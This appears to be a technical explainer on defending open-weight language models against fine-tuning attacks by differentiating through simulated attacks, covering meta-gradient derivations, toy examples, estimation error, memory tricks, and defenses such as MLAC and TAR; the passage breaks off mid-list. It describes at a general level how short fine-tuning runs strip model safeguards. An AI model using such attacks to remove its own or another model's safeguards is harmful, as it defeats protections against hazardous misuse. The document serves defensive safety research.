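# Approximating the gradient through a simulated fine-tuning attack

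## The gradient of the loss after an attack

Anyone can download an open-weight language model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. A fine-tuning attack on such a model is a short extra training run that removes its safeguards. The attacker collects prompts paired with harmful answers and trains the downloaded copy on them until it gives similar answers. Attackers can disable a filter shipped with the model by removing the code that blocks harmful uses, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves, which fine-tuning changes.

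A fine-tuning attack can reverse current protections with fewer than 100 training examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tampered with all 21 open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but that even the best defenses last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. They also say that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, so a defense can only increase the amount of fine-tuning an attack needs. Resistance is therefore a matter of degree, which researchers measure after a real attack by either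 the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects (harmful accuracy) or the share of harmful requests it fulfils (attack success rate).

Ordinary safety training makes harmful answers unlikely at the weights the developer releases, but it does not constrain the weights an attacker will use, which are a hundred training steps away. A defender can simulate the attack first by copying the model, fine-tuning the copy on harmful data, and measuring how safe the copy still is. The defender then changes the original weights so that the next copy is safer after the attack. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried this on a small text classifier in *Self-Destructing Models*, and Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to large language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

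The fine-tuning run on the copy is the simulated attack, or inner loop. The defender's updates to the original weights are the outer loop. At each outer update, the defender computes a post-attack loss, which is the defender's loss at the weights the attack ends with. A low value means that the attacked copy is still safe. To lower this loss, the defender needs the meta-gradient, which is the gradient of the loss (the vector of slopes, one per weight) with respect to the weights *before* the attack.

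The post-attack loss is a proxy for resistance, so even an exact meta-gradient is only the gradient of a proxy. Attack success rate can't be used directly because it is a count of harmful answers and has no useful gradient. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces the PATCHER defense, therefore uses a loss that falls as the model assigns more probability to safe answers. Defenses usually add a second loss to keep the model useful. This loss is evaluated at the unattacked weights, so its gradient is straightforward to compute.

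### Differentiating through the attack

Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $L_{\text{atk}}$ the loss the attacker minimizes, $L_{\text{def}}$ the defender's loss, $\eta$ the attacker's learning rate and $K$ the number of attack steps. With plain gradient descent the attack is

$$z_0 = \theta, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \nabla L_{\text{atk}}(z_t), \qquad t = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

The post-attack loss is $L_{\text{def}}(z_K)$. It depends on the original weights $\theta$ only through $z_K$, which is the result of $K$ updates, so deriving its gradient requires tracking a small change in $\theta$ through each update.

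Take one step. Suppose something nudges $z_t$ by a small vector $\delta$. The nudge carries over to $z_{t+1}$, but the attacker now computes the gradient at a slightly different place, and the gradient there differs by $H_t\delta$. Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the attack loss at $z_t$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. After the step the nudge has become $\delta - \eta H_t \delta$, or $(I - \eta H_t)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Applying this from the first step to the last gives the attack Jacobian, the matrix that says how the attacked weights change when the original weights change slightly:

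$$\frac{\partial z_K}{\partial \theta} = (I - \eta H_{K-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_1)(I - \eta H_0).$$

By the chain rule, the meta-gradient is the transpose of this matrix times the gradient of the defender's loss at $z_K$. Hessians are symmetric, so transposing merely reverses the order of the factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{def}}(z_K) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K).$$

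*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) derived this formula before it was used in defenses. The derivation is for model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for initial weights that can learn a new task in a few training steps. *Theoretical Convergence of Multi-Step Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Ji, Yang and Liang, 2020) gives the version with different losses in the inner and outer loops. In MAML, those two losses measure the same task on different data. A defender instead uses an outer loss that opposes the attacker's inner loss, but the algebra is the same.

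The product is easiest to read from right to left. The vector $\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K)$ is the gradient of the defender's loss with respect to the attacked weights. Multiplying it by $(I - \eta H_{K-1})$ gives the gradient with respect to the weights one step earlier. Each further factor goes back one more step, until multiplying by $(I - \eta H_0)$ gives the gradient with respect to $\theta$.

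A factor's effect on the vector depends on the curvature of the attack loss. Along an eigenvector of $H_t$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the loss has curvature $\lambda$ and the factor multiplies the vector's component by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0$, the loss is flat in that direction and the step leaves a change to the original weights unchanged. If $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the change shrinks because the attacker's gradient step moves the displaced weights back toward the same minimum along that direction. If $\eta\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots the minimum, so the change shrinks and flips sign. Above 2, the change flips sign and grows, and the attack is unstable in that direction. If $\lambda$ is negative, the step moves nearby starting points further apart, so the change grows.

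The effect of curvature compounds over the steps of an attack. With $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, a single step removes only one percent of a change, but after 500 steps less than 0.7 percent of the change is left. Negative curvature of the same size would multiply the change by more than 140 over the same 500 steps. Ji and colleagues get their convergence guarantee for MAML by shrinking the inner learning rate in inverse proportion to the number of inner steps, which keeps the whole product bounded. A defender can impose this limit on a simulated attack, but a real attacker can use whatever learning rate works.

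The formula makes two simplifications. Real attackers mostly use optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each weight's update using running averages of past gradients. The chain rule still applies, but each factor becomes the Jacobian of that optimizer's update, and one must differentiate through the running averages as well as the weights. Also, in a large network the Hessians at different steps have different eigenvectors, so one can follow a single direction through the attack and multiply numbers only in special cases.

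### A two-coordinate example

A model with two weights is such a case. Let the attack loss be

$$L_{\text{atk}}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(5 z_1^2 + 0.1 z_2^2\right),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ now stand for the two coordinates of $z$. The start is $\theta = (1, 1)$, the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$ and the attack runs for $K = 10$ steps. The defender's loss is $L_{\text{def}}(z) = -z_1 - z_2$. The attacker drives both coordinates toward zero, and the defender wants both to be large when the attack is over.

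The Hessian is the same everywhere, a diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 0.1. Each attack step therefore multiplies the first coordinate by $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and the second by $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.99$. Ten steps keep $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ of the first coordinate and $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$ of the second, so the attack ends at about $(0.001, 0.904)$. These two fractions are also the diagonal entries of the attack Jacobian. The defender's gradient at the end of the attack is $(-1, -1)$, and the exact meta-gradient is

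$$g = -(0.001,\ 0.904).$$

Raising either coordinate is equally useful to the defender at the end of the attack, but not before it. If the defender raises the first coordinate of $\theta$ by 1 before the attack, only 0.001 of that gain remains afterward. The same increase in the second coordinate leaves 0.904, more than 900 times as much. The exact meta-gradient therefore points almost entirely along the second coordinate. In a real model, changes that the attack erases can also do harm, since any change to the weights may disturb abilities that the defender wants to keep.

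With an outer learning rate of 0.1, one outer step against $g$ moves $\theta$ to about $(1.0001, 1.0904)$ and lowers the post-attack loss from $-0.905$ to $-0.987$. A step of the same length along the first coordinate alone would lower the loss by less than 0.0001.

The example is simpler than a language model in one important respect: its attack Jacobian does not depend on where the attack starts, because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. In a neural network, every outer update changes the path of the next attack and all the Hessians along it.

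### Measuring the error of an estimate

Let $\hat g$ be an estimate of the exact meta-gradient $g$. The relative gradient error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the exact gradient:

$$\sigma = \frac{\lVert \hat g - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* uses this measure and takes $g$ to be the meta-gradient for an attack as long as the one the model will face after release. This choice matters because a defender might differentiate a 50-step simulated attack exactly and still have a poor estimate of the meta-gradient for a 500-step attack.

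The value 1 is a threshold. Write $\hat g = g + e$, where the error $e$ has length $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. Then

$$g \cdot \hat g = \lVert g\rVert^2 + g\cdot e \ \ge\ (1-\sigma)\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

If $\sigma < 1$, the right-hand side is positive, so a sufficiently small step against $\hat g$ must lower the post-attack loss. The smaller $\sigma$ is, the larger the guaranteed decrease. If $\sigma \geq 1$, a decrease is no longer guaranteed, though the estimate may still be good. For example, the relative error is 1 both for an estimate of $2g$, which halving the learning rate corrects, and for an estimate of zero, which gives no direction for the step.

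Cosine similarity tells these apart. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

$$\cos(\hat g, g) = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert},$$

and it equals 1 when the directions agree, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they are opposite. It is 1 for $2g$ and undefined for zero. For $\sigma < 1$ the two measures are linked, because the cosine can then be no lower than $\sqrt{1 - \sigma^2}$. Cosine similarity ignores length altogether, which is reasonable if a constant adjustment to the learning rate can correct it. It is less reasonable when the defender adds the meta-gradient to the gradient of a second loss that protects usefulness, since an estimate of twice the right length then shifts the balance between safety and usefulness.

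If a method estimated the gradient in the two-coordinate example as $-(0.5, 0.904)$, the second coordinate would be correct, but the first should be zero. The estimate's relative gradient error is about 0.55 and its cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.88. A small step against it still lowers the post-attack loss, but a good part of the movement is wasted on the first coordinate.

Neither measure shows where an error comes from. Defenders compute gradients on minibatches, small random samples of the data, so $\hat g$ varies from one draw to the next. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

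$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g - g\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat g] - g\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2.$$

The first part is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over every possible draw. The second is the variance, the scatter around that average. Larger batches reduce the variance, and the scatter partly cancels over many outer updates, but neither larger batches nor more updates remove the bias. Bias can push the weights in the same wrong direction update after update, so two estimates with equal $\sigma$ on a single update may lead to quite different models.

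Sampling can produce bias too. Ji and colleagues analyze an estimator that draws fresh, independent batches for each Hessian and for the final gradient. Each of these is unbiased at the weights where it is computed, but sampling noise moves those weights away from the ones full-data gradient descent would reach, so the product is a biased estimate of the full-data gradient. Whether this counts as an error depends on the target. If the defender wants the gradient of the average post-attack loss over randomly sampled attacks, differentiating exactly through one sampled attack gives an unbiased estimate. In reinforcement learning, *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces a further problem to Hessian estimates that become biased once the inner loop has more than one step. This bias arises because the data depend on the weights, which they do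 not when an attacker fine-tunes on a fixed dataset. The two-coordinate example involves no sampling, so any error in it is bias.

### Ways around the exact computation

A single Hessian of a model with 1.5 billion weights would have more than $2 \times 10^{18}$ entries. Software avoids building it because the formula only needs products of Hessians with vectors. But computing those products requires the weights from every step of the attack, in reverse order, so most defenses approximate the gradient instead.

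A first-order estimate replaces the attack Jacobian with the identity matrix, which leaves $\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K)$ as the estimate. A gradient-difference estimate keeps some curvature information by subtracting gradients taken at two nearby sets of weights. A shortened attack has fewer steps than the attack the defense must withstand. With a truncated backward pass, the defender simulates the full attack but differentiates through only some of its steps. The defender can also compute the attack displacement, $z_K - \theta$, once and reuse it for many outer updates by adding it to the current weights. Implicit differentiation assumes the attack has converged and derives the attack Jacobian from the conditions that hold at its end point, without using the path the attack took.

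## Backpropagating through the whole simulated attack

To compute the meta-gradient exactly, a defender applies the factors $I - \eta H_t$ one at a time, from the last attack step back to the first, using weights saved during the attack. Let $v_t$ be the gradient of the post-attack loss with respect to the attacked weights at step $t$. The backward pass is

$$v_K = \nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K), \qquad v_t = v_{t+1} - \eta H_t v_{t+1}, \qquad t = K-1, \dots, 0,$$

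and its last vector, $v_0$, is the meta-gradient. In the two-coordinate example the pass starts from $v_{10} = (-1, -1)$. One step back the vector is $(-0.5, -0.99)$, two steps back it is about $(-0.25, -0.98)$, and after all ten it is $-(0.001, 0.904)$, which is $g$.

This order, from a single output number back to many inputs, is called reverse mode. It needs memory for the whole sequence of weights. Forward mode carries derivatives along with the attack, from its first step to its last. It needs no saved weights, but to recover the whole gradient it has to carry the attack Jacobian, a matrix whose size is the number of weights squared. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this tradeoff. With billions of weights, the Jacobian is too large to store, so only reverse mode is conceivable.

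Software gets each Hessian-vector product by differentiating twice. The dot product of the attack gradient with a fixed vector $v$ is a single number, and the gradient of that number is

$$\nabla_z \big( \nabla L_{\text{atk}}(z) \cdot v \big) = H v.$$

In the example, the attack gradient is $(5z_1, 0.1z_2)$. Its dot product with $(-1,-1)$ is $-5z_1 - 0.1z_2$. The gradient of this dot product is $(-5, -0.1)$, which is exactly the Hessian times $(-1,-1)$. Computing the product this way takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient.

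The two differentiations can use different modes. Applying reverse mode twice requires storing intermediate results from the inner backward pass, whereas applying forward mode to the reverse-mode gradient avoids this. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* that every open-source repository they checked applied reverse mode twice. Their method, MixFlow-MG, rewrites the inner update so that the software can use forward mode over reverse mode, and the gradient remains exact. In a representative setting, it cut the memory for intermediate results by up to 95 percent and running time by 25 percent. One of their toy tests differentiates with respect to the starting weights, as a defender must, but its inner loop has only two steps.

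### Memory and recomputation

The weights from each attack step still have to be stored. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 16 gigabytes, so saving a copy from each of 500 steps takes 8 terabytes. If the attacker uses Adam, which keeps two running averages per weight, storing those at the same precision triples the total. Activations, the intermediate values inside the network, would add far more, but the backward pass can recompute them one step at a time from the saved weights. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) notes that without this recomputation, backpropagating through the training of even a handwritten-digit classifier would require terabytes.

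Checkpointing extends the same idea to the weights. The defender saves them only at some steps. When the backward pass reaches a stretch with no saved weights, the defender reruns the attack from the checkpoint before it. For a 500-step attack, saving every 25th step means holding 20 checkpoints plus the 25 steps of the current stretch, or 45 sets of weights instead of 500. The reruns add up to about one extra run of the attack.

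Engstrom and colleagues apply this recursively in an algorithm called REPLAY. It splits the run into $k$ segments, saves the training state at the start of each, and splits each segment again when the backward pass reaches it. This requires on the order of $k \log_k K$ saved states and a total of $1 + \log_k K$ training runs. For $K = 512$ steps, $k = 8$ requires roughly 24 saved states and 4 runs, while $k = 2$ requires roughly 18 states and 10 runs. The replay must reproduce the original run exactly, so the data order and all random numbers have to be fixed. Engstrom and colleagues reject the alternative of saving nothing and running the optimizer backward, because even plain stochastic gradient descent isn't reversible in general, and rounding errors accumulate where reversal is possible.

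So the memory limit can be worked around, but time becomes a larger obstacle. Each outer update requires running the attack, replaying its steps, and computing a Hessian-vector product for each step. An estimate that skips the backward pass requires only one attack and a single gradient at the end, and it needs only the current weights in memory. Defenses make hundreds or thousands of outer updates, each with a new attack, and the full method repeats the extra computation in every update.

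### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

Backpropagating through the whole attack takes a modest amount of memory when the model is small and the attack is short. Henderson and colleagues used a small model and short attacks with their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). Their language model, BERT-tiny, has about 4.4 million weights, so sixteen saved copies fit in 300 megabytes.

The task they wanted to keep was predicting a person's profession from a short biography, and the task they wanted to block was predicting the person's gender. One network feeds two small output layers, one per task. At each outer update, a simulated attacker trains a copy of the network and the gender layer for $K$ steps, using Adam. MLAC measures the gender loss on a separate batch after *every* step, and the defender lowers

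$$L_{\text{prof}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{gender}}(z_k).$$

The first term preserves profession prediction, and the second rewards a high gender loss throughout the attack. The outer loop also makes the attacker stronger by training the gender layer's starting values and the attack's learning rate to *lower* the same averaged loss.

With only two labels, a defender can raise the gender loss by making the model confidently choose the wrong one, which an attacker can undo by swapping the labels. MLAC prevents this by fitting the best linear correction to the gender outputs before it measures the loss. Henderson and colleagues found that this correction improved blocking only modestly.

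Averaging the defender's loss over the attack steps changes the gradient, because the backward pass adds a term, $\frac{1}{K}\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_t)$, at each step. If the defender in the two-coordinate example averages $-z_1 - z_2$ over all ten steps, the exact gradient becomes about $-(0.100, 0.947)$. The first coordinate has a hundred times the weight it has in $g$, because raising it helps for the first few attack steps, even though almost none of the increase remains by the tenth. This vector has a relative gradient error of 0.12 as an estimate of $g$, but it is the correct gradient of the averaged loss, which also rewards delaying the attacker.

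Neither version of the paper states whether the gradient included the second-order terms (the Hessian part of each factor). It probably did, which would make MLAC an exact-gradient defense, though the evidence, a default setting in its software, is indirect. MLAC uses "higher", a library that Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* for differentiating through training loops. The library keeps the weights, gradients and activations from each inner step and includes the Hessian in the backward recursion. According to higher's *Top-Level Functions*, the setting that allows backpropagation through the optimizer is on by default. Gradients reach the original weights only if a different setting is changed from its default.

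The experiment used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Henderson and colleagues replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their". With the original pronouns, even a randomly initialized network could learn to predict gender with over 90 percent accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining could add little. They ran MLAC for 50,000 outer updates and then attacked the resulting model with 20, 50, 100 or 200 labeled biographies. For each attack, they ran 50 trials to find the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of frozen layers. They tuned on the full evaluation set, which favors the attacker, and repeated the search with six random seeds.

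At every dataset size, the attacked MLAC model predicted gender about as well as a randomly initialized network after the same attack, so pretraining no longer helped the attacker. The MLAC model could still predict profession. Adversarial censoring, an older method equivalent to MLAC with $K = 0$ and no linear correction, had no visible effect on gender accuracy after fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues report the gender results only as curves, on an axis from about 55 to 80 percent accuracy.

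Henderson and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attack, with $K$ at 0, 4 and 16. At 16 steps the resistance was close to that of a random network, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. They conclude that meta-learning is necessary for blocking the task. The comparison supports simulating an attack, but it is weaker evidence for *differentiating* through one, because going from $K = 0$ to $K = 16$ changes both the weights at which the defender measures the loss and the gradient computed there. They do not report a run with $K = 16$ and the Hessian terms switched off, which would separate the two effects. Fine-tuning a model this small for binary classification is also very different from fine-tuning a language model to answer hazardous questions.

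### When the exact gradient misleads

A meta-gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the original weights, but an outer update makes a finite change, whose effect after many attack steps can differ greatly from what the meta-gradient predicts.

If the factors $I - \eta H_t$ stretch some direction step after step, the meta-gradient grows exponentially with the length of the attack. This happens in the two-coordinate example when the attacker's learning rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The first coordinate's factor becomes $1 - 0.5 \times 5 = -1.5$, so ten steps multiply a change in that coordinate by about 57.7. The exact meta-gradient becomes about $-(57.7, 0.599)$, almost entirely along the coordinate that had little effect at the lower learning rate. An attacker would abandon this run because the weights diverge, but negative curvature can stretch changes in the same way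 during an attack that succeeds.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran into such gradients when they trained small neural networks to act as optimizers (*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, 2018). Their example is a single weight and a loss with two minima, where the optimizer's momentum determines which minimum the weight ends in. After a few steps the final loss varies smoothly with the momentum, but after many steps it is nearly discontinuous at the values where the weight switches from one minimum to the other. Near these values the gradient is enormous, but it describes the loss only over a tiny interval of momentum.

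Neural networks behaved similarly. Metz and colleagues trained a two-layer network with Adam for 40 steps, at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness fixed. The runs began close together and ended at drastically different weights. Metz and colleagues varied the learning rate rather than the starting weights, but the effects of both kinds of change pass through the same product of step Jacobians. Clipping a huge meta-gradient to a maximum length limits the damage from one outer update but does not correct the gradient's direction.

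Their remedy was to smooth the outer loss by averaging it over small random perturbations of the optimizer's parameters. They estimated the gradient of the smoothed loss both by backpropagation and by evolution strategies, a method that uses only loss values at the perturbed points. Compared with the evolution strategies estimate, the backpropagated estimate had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower early in training but about twenty orders of magnitude higher later, so they weighted each estimate by the inverse of its variance. However, their optimizer had only about a thousand parameters, and an estimate from loss values alone becomes much noisier when there are billions.

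Engstrom and colleagues found that exact gradients through standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful, so they looked for routines with smoother outer losses. Their test, which they call metasmoothness, trains the model three times at equally spaced settings and checks whether the slope between the first two agrees with the slope between the last two. On a small image classifier, wider layers, normalization before the activation function and a smaller scale for the final output helped. The smoothest routines kept near-optimal accuracy, and the metasmoothness score strongly predicted whether gradient steps would change the outer loss as intended.

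A defender can use only part of this. The defender can choose a smooth routine for the simulated attack but can't choose the one a real attacker will use. An exact gradient through the simulated attack may therefore be useful but still be the gradient for a different attack from the one the real attacker runs.

The opposite failure occurs when the attack converges. If it always reaches the same minimum, the end point doesn't depend on the start and the meta-gradient goes to zero. If the example's attack runs for 1,000 steps instead of 10, at the original learning rate, only about 0.00004 of a change to the second starting coordinate remains at the end, and essentially none of a change to the first. That gradient is accurate, since no small change to $\theta$ will protect this model from an attacker who trains for that long. If the attack loss has several minima, the meta-gradient can be accurate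 but unhelpful, because it vanishes inside each basin even where a larger change to $\theta$ would send the attack into a safer one. The meta-gradient doesn't vanish along directions in which the attack loss is flat, and a network with far more weights than the attacker has examples may have many such directions.

Over the 1,000-step attack, the gradient of MLAC's averaged loss is about $-(0.001, 0.099)$, roughly 2,300 times larger than the gradient of the final loss alone. The defender can still slow the attack even when it can't change where the attack ends.

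A related problem arises when the defender estimates the derivative of a fully converged solution by unrolling a finite number of steps. As the number of steps grows, the unrolled derivative can move away from the true one before converging to it. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) explains why. Leaving the early iterations out of the derivative computation reduces the problem and saves memory. The problem does not arise for an attack of fixed length, because the unrolled derivative is then exact by definition.

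### Sign-based updates and Adam

Some optimizers discard the size of the gradient. A sign-based attacker updates

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla L_{\text{atk}}(z_t)\big),$$

so every weight moves by exactly $\eta$ in one direction or the other. A tiny change to the weights almost never flips a sign. The derivative of the sign term is therefore zero almost everywhere, each step's Jacobian is the identity, and the exact meta-gradient is just $\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K)$. It contains no curvature at all.

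The attack still depends on curvature, through the sign flips. In the two-coordinate example with a sign-based attacker, $\eta = 0.08$ and 20 steps, each coordinate falls from 1 to 0.04 in twelve steps and then alternates between $0.04$ and $-0.04$, ending at $0.04$. The exact meta-gradient is $-(1, 1)$, which implies that any increase survives the attack in full. An increase of 0.03 in the first coordinate does survive, and the coordinate ends at 0.07. But an increase of 0.05 makes it end at $-0.07$, lower than with no change. The final coordinate is a sawtooth function of its starting value. It rises with slope 1 and drops abruptly at regular intervals, so it never gets further than 0.08 from zero unless it starts too far away for the attacker to reach zero in 20 steps. The derivative doesn't account for these drops, which cancel everything the defender gains.

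Adam resembles this at its first step. It divides a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. At the first step, after Adam's standard correction for empty averages, each contains only the current gradient $a$ of a weight, so the update is

$$-\eta\,\frac{a}{|a| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. For most values of $a$ this is nearly $\pm\eta$. The derivative of the fraction is $\epsilon/(|a|+\epsilon)^2$, which is about 0.01 for a gradient of 0.001 but $10^8$ for a gradient of zero. A one-step Adam attack can thus have a Jacobian close to the identity for most weights and enormous entries for weights with almost no gradient.

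Curvature matters again from the second step on, because the averages now combine gradients from different points. With Adam's usual settings, a weight whose gradient has halved since the first step moves by $0.93\eta$, an amount that depends on how quickly the gradient changed. The initial values of the averages also matter. In one of their meta-learning experiments, Grefenstette and colleagues started the inner Adam with the outer one's averages, so that its first step was no longer sign-like. A defender who did the same would start the simulated attack with averages from defensive updates, while a real attacker usually starts with averages of zero.

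For a purely sign-based attack, the first-order estimate equals the exact meta-gradient, so its relative gradient error is zero. A defender who follows it still steps into the drops of the sawtooth. A small error therefore helps only if the exact gradient is a good direction to follow.

### Exact and unbiased gradients for large models

Engstrom and colleagues say that REPLAY can compute exact gradients for models with billions of weights and thousands of training steps. They used it to choose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, training only a low-rank set of added weights. Compared with using all the data, accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on a reasoning benchmark and 1.3 points on a general-knowledge one. They optimized how much each training example counted, but the backward pass also computes the gradient with respect to the initial state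 of training, which a defender needs, so REPLAY would need little change.

Shen and colleagues avoid storing the attack at all by giving up exactness for an unbiased estimate. Their method, forward-gradient unrolling, draws a random vector $r$ whose entries are $1$ or $-1$ and carries it forward with the attack:

$$u_0 = r, \qquad u_{t+1} = u_t - \eta H_t u_t.$$

At the end, the dot product of $u_K$ with $\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K)$ equals $g \cdot r$, the slope of the post-attack loss along $r$. The estimate of $g$ is $(g \cdot r)\,r$. In the two-coordinate example, $r = (1, 1)$ gives $-(0.905, 0.905)$ and $r = (1, -1)$ gives $(0.903, -0.903)$. Both are poor estimates, but their average is exactly $g$.

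Memory use no longer grows with the number of attack steps, but the variance of the gradient estimate increases with the number of weights. Averaging over $b$ random vectors gives an expected squared relative error of $(N-1)/b$ for $N$ weights. With 8 billion weights and 100 vectors, the error is typically about 9,000 times as large as the gradient itself. Shen and colleagues respond that other random-direction methods fine-tune large language models successfully with very few directions, despite similarly poor theoretical error bounds. They suggest starting with a biased method that needs less computation and switching to theirs once progress stalls. A defender could also reduce $N$ by changing only a small set of weights.

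Randomizing the *length* of the attack is another way to remove bias. Beatson and Adams (2019), in *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums*, write the gradient of a long loop as a sum of differences. If $G_n$ is the meta-gradient of an $n$-step attack and $G_0 = 0$, then

$$G_K = \sum_{n=1}^{K} (G_n - G_{n-1}).$$

In the simplest version, the defender draws a length $n$ with probability $q(n)$ and uses $(G_n - G_{n-1})/q(n)$ as the estimate. Most draws can be short, and the average is still the gradient for the full attack. The amount of compute saved depends on how fast the differences shrink. Beatson and Adams prove bounds on compute and variance that don't grow with the length of the loop if the differences decay geometrically, or as a power of $n$ that falls faster than $n^{-3/2}$. In the two-coordinate example, the second coordinate's differences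 shrink by only 1 percent per step, so for a very long attack the sampled lengths would have to average about 100 steps. If the meta-gradient explodes, the differences don't shrink at all.

No published defense appears to have used REPLAY, MixFlow-MG, forward-gradient unrolling or randomized telescoping sums for tamper resistance. Their developers tested them on problems such as data selection, learning-rate tuning and data condensation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples. MLAC, which simulated 16 attack steps on BERT-tiny, is still the clearest case of a defense that probably backpropagated through its whole simulated attack.

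## First-order estimates that ignore the attack's curvature

The cheapest way to get a gradient out of a simulated attack is to skip the backward pass. The defender runs the attack on a copy of the model, computes the gradient of the defender's loss at the attacked weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$\hat g = \nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K),$$

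where $\beta$ is the outer learning rate. This is the first-order estimate, the exact meta-gradient with the identity matrix in place of the attack Jacobian. It still depends on the attack, because the attack determines $z_K$. But a defender who uses it assumes that every change to the original weights survives the attack in full.

In the two-coordinate example, the defender's gradient is $(-1,-1)$ everywhere, so the first-order estimate is $-(1, 1)$, while the exact meta-gradient is $-(0.001, 0.904)$. This gives a relative gradient error of 1.11 and a cosine similarity of 0.71. Almost all the error is in the first coordinate, where the attack erases 99.9 percent of any change.

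A relative error above 1 means that a decrease in the post-attack loss is no longer guaranteed, yet a small step against this estimate does lower the loss. If the attack loss has the same Hessian everywhere, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $v_i$ are the components of $\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K)$ along its eigenvectors, then

$$g \cdot \hat g = \sum_i v_i^2\,(1 - \eta\lambda_i)^K.$$

If $\eta\lambda_i \le 1$ for every $i$, no term is negative, so the estimate never points uphill. In the example, a step along the estimate achieves 71 percent of the decrease from an exact step of the same length.

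The wasted movement does more harm when the defender also wants to keep the model useful. If the defender adds a penalty of half the squared distance from the starting weights $(1,1)$, the combined loss starts at $-0.905$. With the exact gradient, the weights settle at about $(1.001, 1.904)$, where the combined loss is $-1.314$. With the first-order estimate, they settle at $(2,2)$, where the combined loss is $-0.811$, which is worse than leaving the model alone. A defender who checked only resistance would not notice the problem, because the post-attack loss is slightly better at $(2,2)$ than at the exact gradient's endpoint. Multiplying the estimate by 0.45 before adding the penalty's gradient is the best choice of scale, but it recovers only half of the possible improvement.

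### Straight-through estimation and first-order MAML

Meta-learning researchers call this estimate first-order MAML. Nichol and colleagues describe the result of the inner loop as the starting weights $\theta$ plus a sum of gradient updates. First-order MAML treats the updates as constants, so the derivative of the final weights with respect to $\theta$ is the identity.

Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacked weights as $\theta + \text{attack}'(\theta)$, where $\text{attack}'$ is the attack displacement, and backpropagate through the displacement with a straight-through estimator, which substitutes a convenient derivative for the true one. The displacement is the sum of updates that first-order MAML holds constant, so the two methods make the same update to the original weights.

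Researchers devised straight-through estimators for neurons with thresholds or random outputs. A threshold's true derivative is zero almost everywhere, so training needs a substitute to proceed. The true derivative of a fine-tuning attack, however, usually contains information about what will survive the attack. The identity is the correct Jacobian only in special cases, such as when the attacker uses just the signs of the gradients.

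### Tampering Attack Resistance

Tamirisa and colleagues call their defense Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, to keep attackers from recovering knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge this is Random Mapping, which trains the model so that its internal activations on hazardous text point toward fixed random vectors, one for each token. The adversarial phase then makes 750 outer updates. For biosecurity, each update goes as follows:

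1. The defender draws a batch of hazardous text that the simulated attacker does not train on.
2. The defender picks one of six attacks. Each trains all the weights for 64 steps with AdamW, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ or $4\times10^{-5}$. The training data come from one of two biology datasets, or from harmless text followed by biology text.
3. The attack runs. Every few steps (Tamirisa and colleagues give every fourth as an example), the defender computes the gradient of the defender's loss at the current attacked weights, always on the same held-out batch, and adds it to a running total.
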